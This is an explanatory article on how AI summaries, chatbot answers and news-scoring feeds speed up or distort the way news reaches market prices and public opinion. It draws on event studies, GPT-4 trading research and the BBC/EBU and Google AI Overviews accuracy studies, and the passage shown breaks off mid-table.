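# How AI summaries speed up or distort the spread of news into market prices and public opinion

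## How news turns into prices and public opinion, and where AI summaries come in

An AI summary is a short text that a language model writes from one or more longer sources. AI summaries often appear as bullet points above a financial news article, a paragraph at the top of a page of search results, or a chatbot's reply to a question about current events. Other AI systems turn each headline into a numerical score that a trading program can use. An "AI intermediary" is any AI system that takes in news and passes on a summary, an answer or a score.

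Few people who act on news witness the events themselves. Shareholders sell because of what they read about a company, and voters judge a government largely on reports of what it did. Economists and communication researchers have long studied how quickly and correctly prices and opinions respond to such reports. AI summaries raise the question again because they may help markets and the public absorb news sooner and more accurately, or they may delay it, exaggerate it and lead many people to the same interpretation.

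### From the event to the trade or the opinion

In a hypothetical example, the chief executive of a company that makes industrial pumps hears from its largest customer on Monday evening that the customer will not renew its contract. Only insiders know of this event until seven on Tuesday morning, when the company discloses the loss in a regulatory filing. A news agency sends out a headline within seconds and an article about twenty minutes later. Software then summarizes the article in a few lines. Some readers sell shares, while others, perhaps in the town where the factory stands, form an opinion about the company or about the minister who promised to protect its jobs.

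AI intermediaries can enter at every link after the event, and the earliest ones serve trading programs rather than people. *Headlines Direct*, from the London Stock Exchange's owner, LSEG, is a feed of Reuters and other headlines, without the articles, for programs that trade on events. Clients receive it inside a data centre in Secaucus, New Jersey, which keeps the delay short. The analytics in LSEG's *News Services* score the text for its tone towards a company (positive, neutral or negative), the company's importance to the story, and the story's similarity to earlier news. That service's archive goes back to 2003, so headline scoring is much older than chatbots. The financial data firm Bloomberg sells similar feeds, and Markets Media's *Bloomberg Offers Customisable News for Systematic Trading* (2026) reported that since March 2026 clients can narrow them to the companies they follow.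 According to A-Team Insight, those feeds also include estimates of the probability that a story will affect prices in the near term. A program with such a feed could sell the pump maker's shares before a person had finished reading the headline.

A fund manager reads the same news as text on a Bloomberg Terminal, the firm's subscription screen for finance professionals. The TRADE's *Bloomberg launches gen AI summarisation tool for news* described three AI-written bullet points at the top of Bloomberg's own articles. InPublishing reported that Bloomberg later extended the bullets to other news sources and presents them as a way to decide which stories to read in depth. A manager who uses them that way still reads the article on the pump maker, but one who reads only the bullets decides without whatever they left out.

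Search summaries tend to appear later. According to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of an annual survey by the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, Google mostly shows original reporting instead of its AI Overviews for queries about breaking or developing news, but does show the summaries for more contextual searches. So a person who looks up the pump maker at five past seven will probably see links to news reports, while a person who asks on Thursday why the contract ended may well get an AI summary.

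People can use a chatbot at almost any stage. They may paste in the filing instead of reading a journalist's article about it, or read the article first and then ask what the loss means for next year's profit. Some brokers offer a chatbot in the same app where customers place orders. The American brokerage app Public has one called Alpha, and *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) analysed more than 40,000 questions that investors had asked it. Investors most often wanted Alpha to explain or interpret something, such as how healthy a company's margins were.

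### What a price does with news

Price discovery is the process by which trading brings information into a market price. *Liquidity and Price Discovery* (O'Hara, 2003) describes a market of informed traders, who know something about an asset's value, and uninformed ones. Informed traders buy what is underpriced and sell what is overpriced. Their trades move the price, and uninformed traders learn from the movement. A price can therefore reflect news that most shareholders have never read. Only some price movement is discovery. Tse and Williams separate the permanent part of a price change, which reflects a new value of the asset, from the temporary part, which comes from frictions such as a brief surplus of sell orders.

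Suppose the pump maker's share was worth 100 and traded at 100, and that without the contract it is worth 90. The price might get there in any of these ways:

| Path | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Return on Tuesday | Return from Tuesday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | −10% | 0% |
| Drifting | 100 | 96 | 94 | 92 | 90 | −4% | −6.3% |
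| Overshooting | 100 | 84 | 87 | 89 | 90 | −16% | +7.1% |

The drifting path shows underreaction, in which the price moves too little at first, then continues in the same direction (drift). The overshooting path shows overreaction, in which the price moves too far at first, then comes part of the way back (reversal).

On Tuesday evening nobody can tell which path the share is on. A fall of 4%, 10% or 16% could be correct, since no exchange publishes the share's true value. The path becomes clear only on Friday, when the figures in the last column are known. Tuesday's traders underreacted if the share keeps falling after the news is out, and overreacted if it recovers.

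One share proves nothing, of course, because prices wobble for all sorts of reasons, and the whole market may have moved that week. Researchers deal with this through the event study, whose standard account is MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*. The central quantity is the abnormal return, the share's actual return minus the return one would have expected without the event:

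AR = R − E(R | X)

Here R is the actual return, and E(R | X) is the expected, or "normal", return given background information X. In one common version, X is the whole market's return, and the researcher uses, say, the 120 trading days before the event to estimate how strongly the share usually moves with the market. If the pump maker's share usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and the market fell 2% on Tuesday, then 2.4 percentage points of a 10% fall were normal and the abnormal return is −7.6%. A simpler version subtracts the return of companies of similar size. Abnormal returns can be small, so researchers often quote them in basis points, which are hundredths of one percent.

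Researchers then average the results across many events. MacKinlay's example uses 600 quarterly earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. He called an announcement good news if earnings beat the analysts' average forecast by more than 2.5%, bad news if they missed it by more than 2.5%, and neutral otherwise, which gave 189 good, 238 bad and 173 neutral cases. For each, he tracked the share price from 20 trading days before the announcement to 20 days after. He included the days before because news can leak. If the pump maker's share price had already fallen on Monday afternoon, Tuesday's fall would understate what the lost contract cost.

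In *A model of investor sentiment*, Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny (1998) say that prices underreact to news if average returns are higher in the period after good news than in the period after bad news. If prices absorbed both kinds of news immediately, the averages would not differ in this way. In the studies they review, shares with the best earnings surprises went on to beat those with the worst by 4.2% over the following 60 trading days, after adjusting for risk. That figure is more than thirty years old, but it shows how slowly prices could absorb public information. Prices overreact if average returns are lower after a long run of good news than after a long run of bad news. Such runs left shares overpriced or underpriced for years. Studies of single news stories apply the same logic over days.

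Tetlock (2011), in *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, studied how share prices react to stale news, meaning reports that repeat what is already public. He measured staleness by how similar a story's text was to the previous ten stories about the same company. Prices moved less on stale stories than on fresh ones, but the move on the day of a stale story tended to reverse in the following week, so even the smaller reaction was partly a mistake. Private investors traded more aggressively on news when it was stale, and the reversal was larger in shares where they did more of the trading. An AI summary of a published article should contain no new facts either. If readers mistake Thursday's summary of Tuesday's filing for a new development, they make the same error. Tetlock's measure might not identify such a summary as stale, since a language model can repeat old facts in entirely new words.

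For markets, "faster" means that more of the eventual price change happens soon after disclosure. On the drifting path, 40% of the change happens on the first day. If AI tools raised that to 70%, they would have sped up price discovery. "Distorted" means that the price moves to a level the information does not justify, as on the overshooting path, where the first-day move is 160% of the eventual change. A tool can do both, for example by trading within a second on a headline it has misjudged.

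The yardstick has weaknesses. The online textbook chapter *Event Studies* lists conditions for reading a price move as the effect of an event: the market must not have priced the event in beforehand, no other news may fall in the same window, and the model of normal returns must be right. A weakness that matters more for AI is that later returns reveal a mistake only if somebody corrects it within the period under study. If most traders rely on the same faulty summary, and the pump maker's share falls to 95 and stays there for a month, the data look exactly as they would if the market had reacted immediately and correctly to slightly milder news.

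### Why a public is harder to measure than a market

Exchanges record trades to the millisecond, so researchers can match them to the moment a headline appeared. Researchers can also compare trading while an AI service is offline with trading at similar times when it is working (an outage study). There is no comparable record of public opinion, so they rely on surveys and experiments. Surveys measure opinion only at intervals and depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. In experiments, some participants read a summary and others read the original article.

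Public opinion also has no equivalent of a later return. The pump maker's price settled at 90, which let the researcher judge what Tuesday's reaction should have been. Opinion about the minister's trade policy has no settling point that would show whether Tuesday's opinion was too harsh. A market also has a means of correction that the public lacks. A few well-informed traders with enough money can push a wrong price back, whereas one well-informed citizen does not shift the average belief of a town. Barberis and colleagues point out that such trading is risky, since the error may grow before it shrinks.

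"Faster" and "distorted" need different definitions for public opinion. News spreads faster through a public if more people know a fact correctly at a given time after its publication. Researchers judge distortion by one of two standards, faithfulness or framing. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports everything in the summary. Testers can check it sentence by sentence, and have done so for AI answers about the news. Framing is the choice of what to stress and what to leave out. A summary may correctly report that the pump maker lost its largest customer but omit that the contract was barely profitable, which leaves readers with too negative a view even though every statement is true. To detect this, researchers have to ask readers of the summary what they believe and compare their answers with those of people who read the full article. This comparison uses the article as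 a stand-in for the truth, although the article has its own framing.

### How many people get news this way

The best international figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), a survey of 97,520 people in 48 markets. On average across the markets, 10% had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source. Use doubled in South Korea, to 14%, and in Greece, to 12%, but did not increase in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. Britain had the lowest figure of all, at 4%.

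Most of these users have not given up on journalism, and 38% of them belong to the group that the Reuters Institute calls "news lovers", compared with 22% of all respondents. They tend to have other sources, which should limit the harm from a single bad answer. They are also more likely to trust news from chatbots, with 44% of users doing so compared with 17% of non-users. In the whole sample, 20% trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. A single survey cannot show whether trust leads people to use chatbots or using them builds trust.

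Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% say they ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news and 34% get summaries, according to Reuters Institute data. A third use a chatbot to judge whether a news source is reliable. The most common reason for using one was to get more depth or explanation (42%), followed by speed (39%). Much of this use is conversation about news people have already seen, rather than a replacement for reading a long article. In those conversations, the AI influences people through interpretation more than through the headline.

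Chatbot users report checking the original story about as often as search users do. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the source, compared with 44% for search engines and 36% for social media. As shares of all respondents, including those who never use the service in question, the figures are 4% for chatbots, 19% for search and 17% for social media. The chatbot figure is so low because only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news in the 27 markets where the survey asked about clicking. These are self-reports, and the institute warns that actual behaviour may differ. Chatbot users who click through are somewhat less likely than search users to want more detail, and more likely to want to verify the story.

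The count covers only standalone chatbots, so it misses people who see an AI summary while searching for something else. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60% of American adults said in February 2026 that they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results. The survey had 5,119 respondents, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The 60% includes people who rarely read the summaries, and the question was not specifically about news. Even so, far more people come across AI summaries than seek them out. Only 1% said in another Pew poll that they turn first to a chatbot for breaking news, according to Mediaite's *New Poll Suggests Americans Are Shunning AI as a Breaking News Source*.

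Generative AI was already in common use two years ago among retail investors, people who trade on their own account. Blankespoor and colleagues surveyed 2,175 of them, about half recruited through the online panel Prolific and half through Public. Some 47% had used generative AI to process financial information or inform an investment decision. Of these users, 41% did so rarely and 32% at least weekly, so about 15% of the whole sample used it at least weekly. Forty percent of users had applied it to news articles and 25% to companies' earnings releases. The most common tasks were explaining something (44%) and defining a financial term (41%), while summarizing was much less common (21%). Nearly two-thirds of all respondents named quicker processing as a benefit of such tools, and 54% named accuracy as a weakness.

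Investors with more training in finance used the tools more, and for harder tasks such as comparing companies. Those with less training were more likely to ask directly for a recommendation, which 27% of the users from Prolific had done. The 47% usage figure is probably too high for private investors as a whole, because people on an online panel and customers of a phone-based broker with its own chatbot are probably more willing than most to try AI tools. But use may have grown since the paper came out in December 2024, when 47% of the non-users said they were likely to start.

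Usage figures don't show how AI tools affect prices and beliefs, and there are four main views on this. The first is that the tools spread news faster and more accurately because they reduce the time and skill needed to understand a filing or an article. The second is that summaries distort the news, both through outright errors and through what they stress and omit. The third is that when many people rely on the same few systems, their mistakes become correlated and no longer average out, even if each answer is usually good. The fourth is that the effect depends on who uses the tools and on whether anyone better informed is watching and able to correct the mistakes.

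## The case that AI makes news spread faster and more accurately

Anyone can download a company's filing, but understanding it takes time and some knowledge of accounting. The case for AI as a help to markets starts from that cost, and goes roughly like this:

1. Because understanding news takes time and skill, many investors act on it late or grasp only part of it.
2. AI cuts the time and skill required.
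3. AI gets the meaning of the news right often enough to be worth following.
4. Traders compete to act on that meaning, and their trades move it into the price.

If all of this is true, prices should reach the right level sooner than they used to, with less drift afterwards.

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, put the argument into a formal model with two kinds of trader. Attentive traders take in most of what a news report implies straight away, while inattentive traders take in a fraction at first and the rest later. The price is a weighted average of everyone's estimates. Suppose that attentive traders see at once that the pump maker's share is now worth 90, that inattentive traders think it is worth 98, and that the attentive ones carry a quarter of the weight. Tuesday's price is then

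0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 98 = 96

which is the first step of the drifting path described earlier. Now give the inattentive traders an AI summary good enough to bring their estimate down to 92. Tuesday's price becomes 91.5, so 85% of the eventual fall happens on the first day instead of 40%. The attentive traders could in principle push the price to 90 without any help, but random buying and selling by others makes that risky, so they stop short. The model also has a quality threshold. Below it, an AI system's readings of the news are too noisy for anyone to trade on them at a profit.

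### News-reading software before language models

*First to "Read" the News* (2020), by von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, studies RavenPack, which scores articles on the Dow Jones newswire for tone and for relevance to each company they mention. Clients received the scores about 300 milliseconds after an article came out.

The effect of such a service is hard to measure because prices move after important news whether or not software flags it. In their 2015 draft, von Beschwitz and colleagues addressed this problem by using RavenPack's errors. RavenPack had rerun old articles through later versions of its software, which were better at judging relevance. Some articles that the newest version rated as highly relevant had originally gone out to clients with a low score, and others with a high one. The researchers found that the articles sent out with the correct high score had more of their two-minute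 price reaction in the first five seconds. The difference was 1.3 percentage points, on an average of about 13%. They found no significant difference between the two groups for the years before RavenPack went live, when nobody could have traded on the scores.

The software made prices react faster, though by very little, and it also caused errors. When RavenPack wrongly scored an irrelevant article as relevant, the price still moved, and the market corrected it after about 30 seconds. People who favour this view can point to the quick correction and to the finding that traders relied more on the scores in industries where they had previously been accurate. However, trading became more expensive in the first seconds after a flagged article, probably because other traders held back for fear of dealing with someone better informed. The published version adds that the software's effect was greatest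 for press releases, where it was good at discounting the company's positive spin, so the gain there was in accuracy as well as speed.

Automated writing had a different effect from automated reading. In October 2014 the Associated Press (AP) began publishing earnings stories that an algorithm assembled from press releases, analysts' forecasts and share prices. These were fill-in-the-blanks articles, far simpler than anything a language model writes, but they took AP's coverage from about 400 companies a quarter to about 4,000. Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu studied 2,268 mostly smaller companies between 2012 and 2015. According to Foster School of Business' *I, Robot Journalist*, which describes the published study, abnormal trading volume after earnings announcements rose by 11% on average once AP covered them this way. (Earlier reports gave a much higher figure: Nieman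 Lab's *The AP's automated coverage of the stock market increases trading* (2016) had 38%.)

The extra trades seem to have come from retail investors, which supports the idea that people respond to news when it is easier to read. But the articles did not improve price discovery. They appeared a few hours after the earnings release, and deHaan pointed out that professional investors had the same information within seconds. A simpler text can bring in more readers without making the price adjust faster if it reaches them after the price has moved.

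### GPT-4 and the headlines

RavenPack's software sorted articles into categories and scored their tone. Language models can also work out what a piece of news implies, and Lopez-Lira and Tang tested how well. The latest version of their paper, from October 2025, covers 159,137 observations of headlines about 4,123 American companies between October 2021 and May 2024. They told GPT-4 to act as a financial expert, say whether each headline was good, bad or uncertain for the company's share price in the short term, and give a one-sentence reason. They scored "good" as 1, "uncertain" as 0 and "bad" as −1.

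A December 2023 headline reported that the health insurer Cigna had dropped its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and planned a large buyback of its own shares. A commercial scoring tool rated the headline as positive for Humana, but GPT-4 rated it as negative because Humana's shareholders had lost the chance of a takeover premium. The case for AI's accuracy depends on this kind of inference, because the headline's wording sounds positive.

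For each day, the researchers formed an imaginary portfolio that bought the shares with good scores and sold short those with bad ones (a bet that they would fall). The portfolio gained during the market's first reaction on 93.3% of days for overnight news and 88.8% for news during trading hours. These are percentages of days, so they don't show that GPT-4 read nine headlines in ten correctly, as people sometimes suggest. A portfolio of many shares can gain on most days even if many individual calls are wrong. The older GPT-3.5 also scored 93% on overnight news, so the direction of the first move can't be very hard to work out. GPT-1, GPT-2 and BERT, a Google model from 2018, all stayed below 65%, which fits the idea of a quality threshold.

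Nobody could have profited from the first price reaction without knowing the news in advance. That reaction shows that GPT-4's assessments of headlines are much like traders', but only later price moves can show whether they are better. Lopez-Lira and Tang therefore also tested a portfolio that traded at the market's opening, after the overnight news was out, and closed its positions the same day. It earned an average of 34 basis points a day before costs, 8 from shares with good news and 26 from those with bad news. Prices drifted a further 19 basis points the next day, with no detectable drift after that.

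The drift was concentrated in small companies. Among the smallest, a good score was associated with a return about 98 basis points higher than a bad score, compared with about 17 for the rest. Lopez-Lira and Tang attribute both patterns to the cost of correcting a wrong price, because small shares are expensive to trade and short selling has additional costs and restrictions. The strategy would have stopped making money if buying and selling a share had cost a combined 20 basis points. These costs may explain why professional traders had not eliminated the drift.

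The drift also depended on the type of news. It was significant after reports of insiders' share dealings, dividend announcements and presentations at healthcare conferences, but not after earnings reports or clinical trial results. The researchers conclude that markets react slowly when news takes more reasoning to understand. Insider dealings fit that explanation well, but dividends don't, because GPT-3.5 interpreted dividend headlines about as well as GPT-4 did. If the news was that easy to interpret, the delay probably had more to do with attention or trading costs, and a more capable model would not remove it.

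### Why the profits shrank

The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which compares average return with how much the return fluctuates, fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang read this decline as a sign that AI was making the market more efficient. The strategy earns money only from the gap between GPT-4's reading of the news and the opening price. As more traders act on similar readings before the market opens, that gap shrinks. If it closed completely in the pump maker's case, the share would open near 90 and a trader who sold it then would gain nothing.

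The timing of the decline only partly fits the spread of generative AI. The largest drop came between late 2021 and 2022, and the public could not use ChatGPT until November 2022. Some professionals started earlier, and Lopez-Lira and Tang cite research that found a sharp rise in asset managers' use of generative AI during 2022. Still, GPT-4 came out only in March 2023, after more than half of the decline had happened. The starting Sharpe ratio of 6.54 may also have been much too high by chance, because a ratio calculated from a single quarter of daily returns has a standard error of about 2.

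Other explanations are possible. Market conditions changed over those years, as the researchers acknowledge. Funds may have improved their older news-scoring software. And the training data for the version of GPT-4 in the test ended in September 2021, so by 2024 its information about the companies was more than two years out of date. Lopez-Lira and Tang call their evidence suggestive, which seems right. Outage studies test the effect of AI more directly.

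Wider use of AI also may not close the gap if the systems interpret the same headline differently. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) asked six leading language models what headlines meant for share prices, and the answers differed substantially. Where the models disagreed more, small companies' prices drifted more after earnings announcements, and large companies' prices were slower to react initially. Disagreement may not be the cause, since confusing news would produce both split opinions and slow prices. But the disagreement does limit the claim that AI interprets news accurately, because conflicting interpretations cannot all be correct.

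### Reading or remembering

A sceptic can object that these models may be recalling what happened to prices rather than interpreting the news. A model trained on text up to 2023 may well have seen articles about how a share moved after a headline from 2020. If researchers then test it on that headline, it can answer correctly from memory, which no trader could have done in 2020. Finance researchers call this lookahead bias.

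Lopez-Lira and Tang used only headlines that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have known the outcome. *DatedGPT* (2026) uses a series of small models, each trained only on text up to a given year. On 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024, a score one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher. The figure was 29.5 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is more than twice the size and has no such restriction. Another comparison found a wider gap, with 29.6 for a model with restricted training data and 35.3 for Llama-2-7B, and memory could account for some of the difference. In both comparisons, most of the predictive power remained when the models could not have known the outcome.

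Two other remedies are less satisfying. Researchers can remove company names so that the model doesn't recognise them, but *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) shows that for earnings calls, losing useful information this way does more harm than the bias. They can instead measure the bias directly. In the test from *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), researchers give a model a date but no headline and ask which way the share moved. The more readily the model gives a definite answer, the more likely it is to be relying on memory.

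A trading agent can understand the news perfectly and still earn nothing extra if the price already reflects it. People who think AI spreads news faster and more accurately expect this to happen once everyone has AI. So two papers from November 2026, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) and *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), don't settle the matter against AI, though their titles seem to. (Beta is the return from simply being in the market, and alpha is any return beyond it.) But if supporters treat profits as proof that AI reads well and a lack of profits as proof that the market has caught up, no trading result can count against their view. They need evidence of good reading that doesn't depend on making money.

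### A live test on earnings announcements

In *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, Koijen and Levy (2026) gave language models the transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results and answer analysts' questions, and asked them to predict the market's reaction. They ran the test as companies reported, so the models could not have memorised the outcome. According to Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves*, the test used three leading models and nearly 2,000 announcements in late 2025.

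The usual explanation for the reaction is the earnings surprise, the difference between a company's earnings and analysts' forecasts. Chicago Booth says it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in same-day price moves, while Koijen and Levy use a benchmark of 8%. Adding a language model's reading of the transcript raised the explained share to between 11% and 16%. The researchers then let the models learn from their errors by keeping a written rulebook, and the best result was close to 20%.

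The rulebooks are readable, and experienced investors would recognise much of what is in them. One method's main lesson was to assume good news is already in the price. Before that, the models had given too much weight to record profits and 20% growth, which for many companies only meet expectations. Another rule marked down young companies whose sales were growing fast but whose losses were not shrinking.

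These results suggest that AI extracts meaning from text that is not captured in the headline numbers. However, about 80% of the variation is unexplained, and the test measures how the market reacted, not how it should have reacted. If investors panic whenever a chief executive sounds gloomy, a model that predicts the panic scores well even if the panic is unjustified.

Koijen and Levy also repeated the test with summaries about 28 times shorter than the transcripts. With these, the models explained 11% to 15% of the variation, compared with 11% to 16% for the full transcripts. A good summary can apparently keep nearly everything in an earnings call that matters for the day's price. However, the reader in this test was another language model, and a person might miss things in a summary that a model would pick up.

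An older paper made a stronger claim about summaries, but its authors have withdrawn it. In *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) used ChatGPT to summarise long corporate documents without constraining the summaries. They reported that the summaries were much shorter than the originals and explained share price reactions better. In their account, companies pad their documents with "bloat" that obscures the information, and summarising removes it. They linked more bloat to less efficient prices. They also reported that summaries amplified a document's tone, whether positive or negative.

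The researchers withdrew the paper in October 2025 because one of them had tried and failed to reproduce key results. The work began with models from early 2023, which are long out of date, so a new study might find something different. For now, the paper is not evidence that summaries improve on their sources or that they exaggerate them. Even if the finding of an amplified tone had held up, it would have supported the case for AI summaries only in part. A stronger tone may help readers notice a document's point, but it may also push the price too far.

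### The same argument for the public

The argument also applies to public opinion, with some changes. Most people spend little time on the news, and many reports assume background knowledge that they lack. An AI summary is quicker to read, and a chatbot can translate a report or put a central bank's statement into plain language. A worker at the pump factory could ask in Polish or Vietnamese what the lost contract means for her job, and get an answer the same morning as the shareholders. If the answers are right, more people will know the facts sooner. The Reuters Institute found that people turn to chatbots for news mainly to get more depth or explanation, which suggests there is demand for this.

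The argument that AI better informs public opinion depends even more heavily on AI understanding current events correctly than the argument about markets does, because the public has no traders to correct its mistakes. The best recent evidence of that understanding comes from forecasting contests. Contestants estimate the probability of future events, usually by finding recent reports and judging what they imply, and the organisers score them once the outcome is known. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines and had never been won by an AI. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26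 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with a lead of 20 points a little over a year earlier.

That is very fast progress, and the systems couldn't have memorized the outcomes, because the events hadn't happened yet. But the contestants were among the best forecasting systems available, and most people get their news answers from a free chatbot or the top of a search page. The contests also score probabilities rather than writing. An AI system might accurately estimate the odds of the minister's resignation and still write a summary that misleads voters about why he had to resign.

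## The case that AI summaries distort the news they carry

A summary has to drop most of its source and reword the rest, and either step can change the meaning. Someone who reads only the summary can't tell when this has happened. Critics argue that AI summaries often change the meaning, and that a fact-check would miss many of these changes because every statement in the summary is true.

### How a summary can go wrong

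Suppose that Tuesday's article about the pump maker reads like this:

> The company said on Tuesday that its largest customer will not renew a contract that ends in March. The contract brought in 22% of last year's sales but only 3% of profit. A union official said she expected the main factory to lose 200 jobs. The chief executive said he had no plans to cut jobs. The trade minister, who promised in May to protect the factory's jobs, will meet the company on Friday.

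An AI summary could get this wrong in at least seven ways:

| Error | Line in the summary | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statement | The company will close its second factory. | The article mentions no second factory. |
| Wrong attribution | The chief executive expects 200 job losses. | The union official made that forecast. |
| Outdated fact | The company expects its largest customer to renew. | This comes from an article published in April, which the AI system also found. |
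| Opinion given as fact | The main factory will lose 200 jobs. | This is one person's forecast, and the chief executive disagrees. |
| Over-broad claim | Pump makers are losing their largest customers. | The article is about one company. |
| Omission | The company has lost a contract worth 22% of its sales. | The contract brought in very little profit. |
| Slanted framing | Months after the minister promised to protect its jobs, the company has lost its largest customer. | Every word is true, but the line suggests that the minister broke his promise. |

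Omission and slanted framing overlap, since leaving out the profit figure is one way to make the news look worse.

Some of these errors would last longer than others. The company could deny the factory closure within minutes, and its share price would probably recover, much as prices did about 30 seconds after RavenPack's software flagged an irrelevant article. Nobody would issue a denial of the line about 22% of sales, though well-informed traders might still correct the price. The town's voters might remember the line about the minister until the next election.

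### Apple's news alerts

In late 2024 Apple began using AI to condense groups of iPhone notifications, including news alerts, into a line or two. In December, iPhone users read a false summary under the BBC's name that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering the head of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. In January a summary of BBC alerts named Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts championship before he had played the final. Another reported that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, when the story was about a different player, from Brazil. Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps that month, and later brought them back as an option with a warning about errors.

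A news alert is already a summary, so Apple's software was shortening text that had almost no context. The software also used a model small enough to run on a phone, so its mistakes are weak evidence about larger systems. The case does show that such errors may hurt the publisher, because the false reports appeared next to the BBC's logo. In a BBC survey of British adults, 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

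### What journalists found in chatbot answers

That survey result appears in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The study is one of the largest tests of how chatbots answer questions about the news. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions, such as why Justin Trudeau had resigned, came from real audience searches, and each prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible.

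Journalists at the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They also rated 353 answers to questions about local stories, but those answers are not in the main figures. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether the chatbot had added its own opinions. They rated each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An issue was significant if it materially affected that aspect of the answer. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the errors, describes a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

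Some 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common problem, and Gemini did far worse on it than the others:

| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France segment as if it were reporting and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information.

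An answer could be entirely correct and still count toward the 45% because it gave no source, so it is a mistake to quote that figure, as people sometimes do, as the share of answers that were false. The share with significant accuracy issues was 20%, and the four chatbots were almost level on that measure, at 18% to 22%.

Many of the inaccuracies were outdated facts. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the chatbots named him as the current pope in some of their answers, and Copilot did so while also giving the date of his death. Other answers misstated the scope of a fact. ChatGPT said there were seven bird flu cases in Britain and Europe, but that figure was for Britain alone. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with those quotations. Perplexity, asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, apparently made up two quotations and altered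 a third.

Some of these mistakes could cost an investor money. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, including ones related to fentanyl. The White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for not stopping fentanyl trafficking. Anyone who relied on Gemini's version would have misjudged which companies the tariffs affected.

The chatbots did worst on fast-moving or complicated stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. This weakens the case that AI helps news spread faster, because speed matters most for stories that are still changing. The chatbots refused to answer only 0.5% of questions. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini had tried to offer an explanation when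 the right answer was that nobody knew.

The study has a few weaknesses. The journalists work for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience, and they didn't rate human-written summaries in the same way, so the 45% has no baseline. The models are also old. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI and Google have both released several generations since.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and the share of the BBC's answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in the six months between the two tests. This improvement is more impressive than it looks because the earlier test used paid versions of some of the chatbots. No third round seems to have been published. In October 2025 the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (*Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content*, 2025),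 but the following July it was still relying on the same figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

### Claims that the cited pages don't support

The EBU and BBC left out Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results, because Google often didn't show them for current news questions. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected these summaries for 40 days in March and April 2026. Each day they ran the searches trending in the United States in 19 categories, using a fresh browser with no history for each search. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of the 55,393 searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

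A language model then split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared each claim with the full text of the pages its overview cited. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The cited pages supported 89% of the claims, at least in general terms. Another 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted one of them, and 1.4% concerned points on which the pages disagreed.

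The study had no category for news, and half of the searches were about sport. The closest categories had a lower share of unsupported claims than average, at 6.4% in politics and 8.6% in business and finance. Google showed overviews for only 7.5% of political searches, compared with 26.2% of business ones. An investor who searches for news is therefore more likely than a voter to see an overview, and each claim in it is slightly more likely to lack support.

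One in nine may sound low, but a summary usually makes several claims. If each has an 11% chance of being unsupported, and the chances are independent, the probability that a summary with five claims contains at least one unsupported claim is

1 − 0.89⁵ ≈ 0.44

or 44%. The same calculation with the study's other rates gives:

| Kind of claim | Share of claims | Chance of at least one in five |
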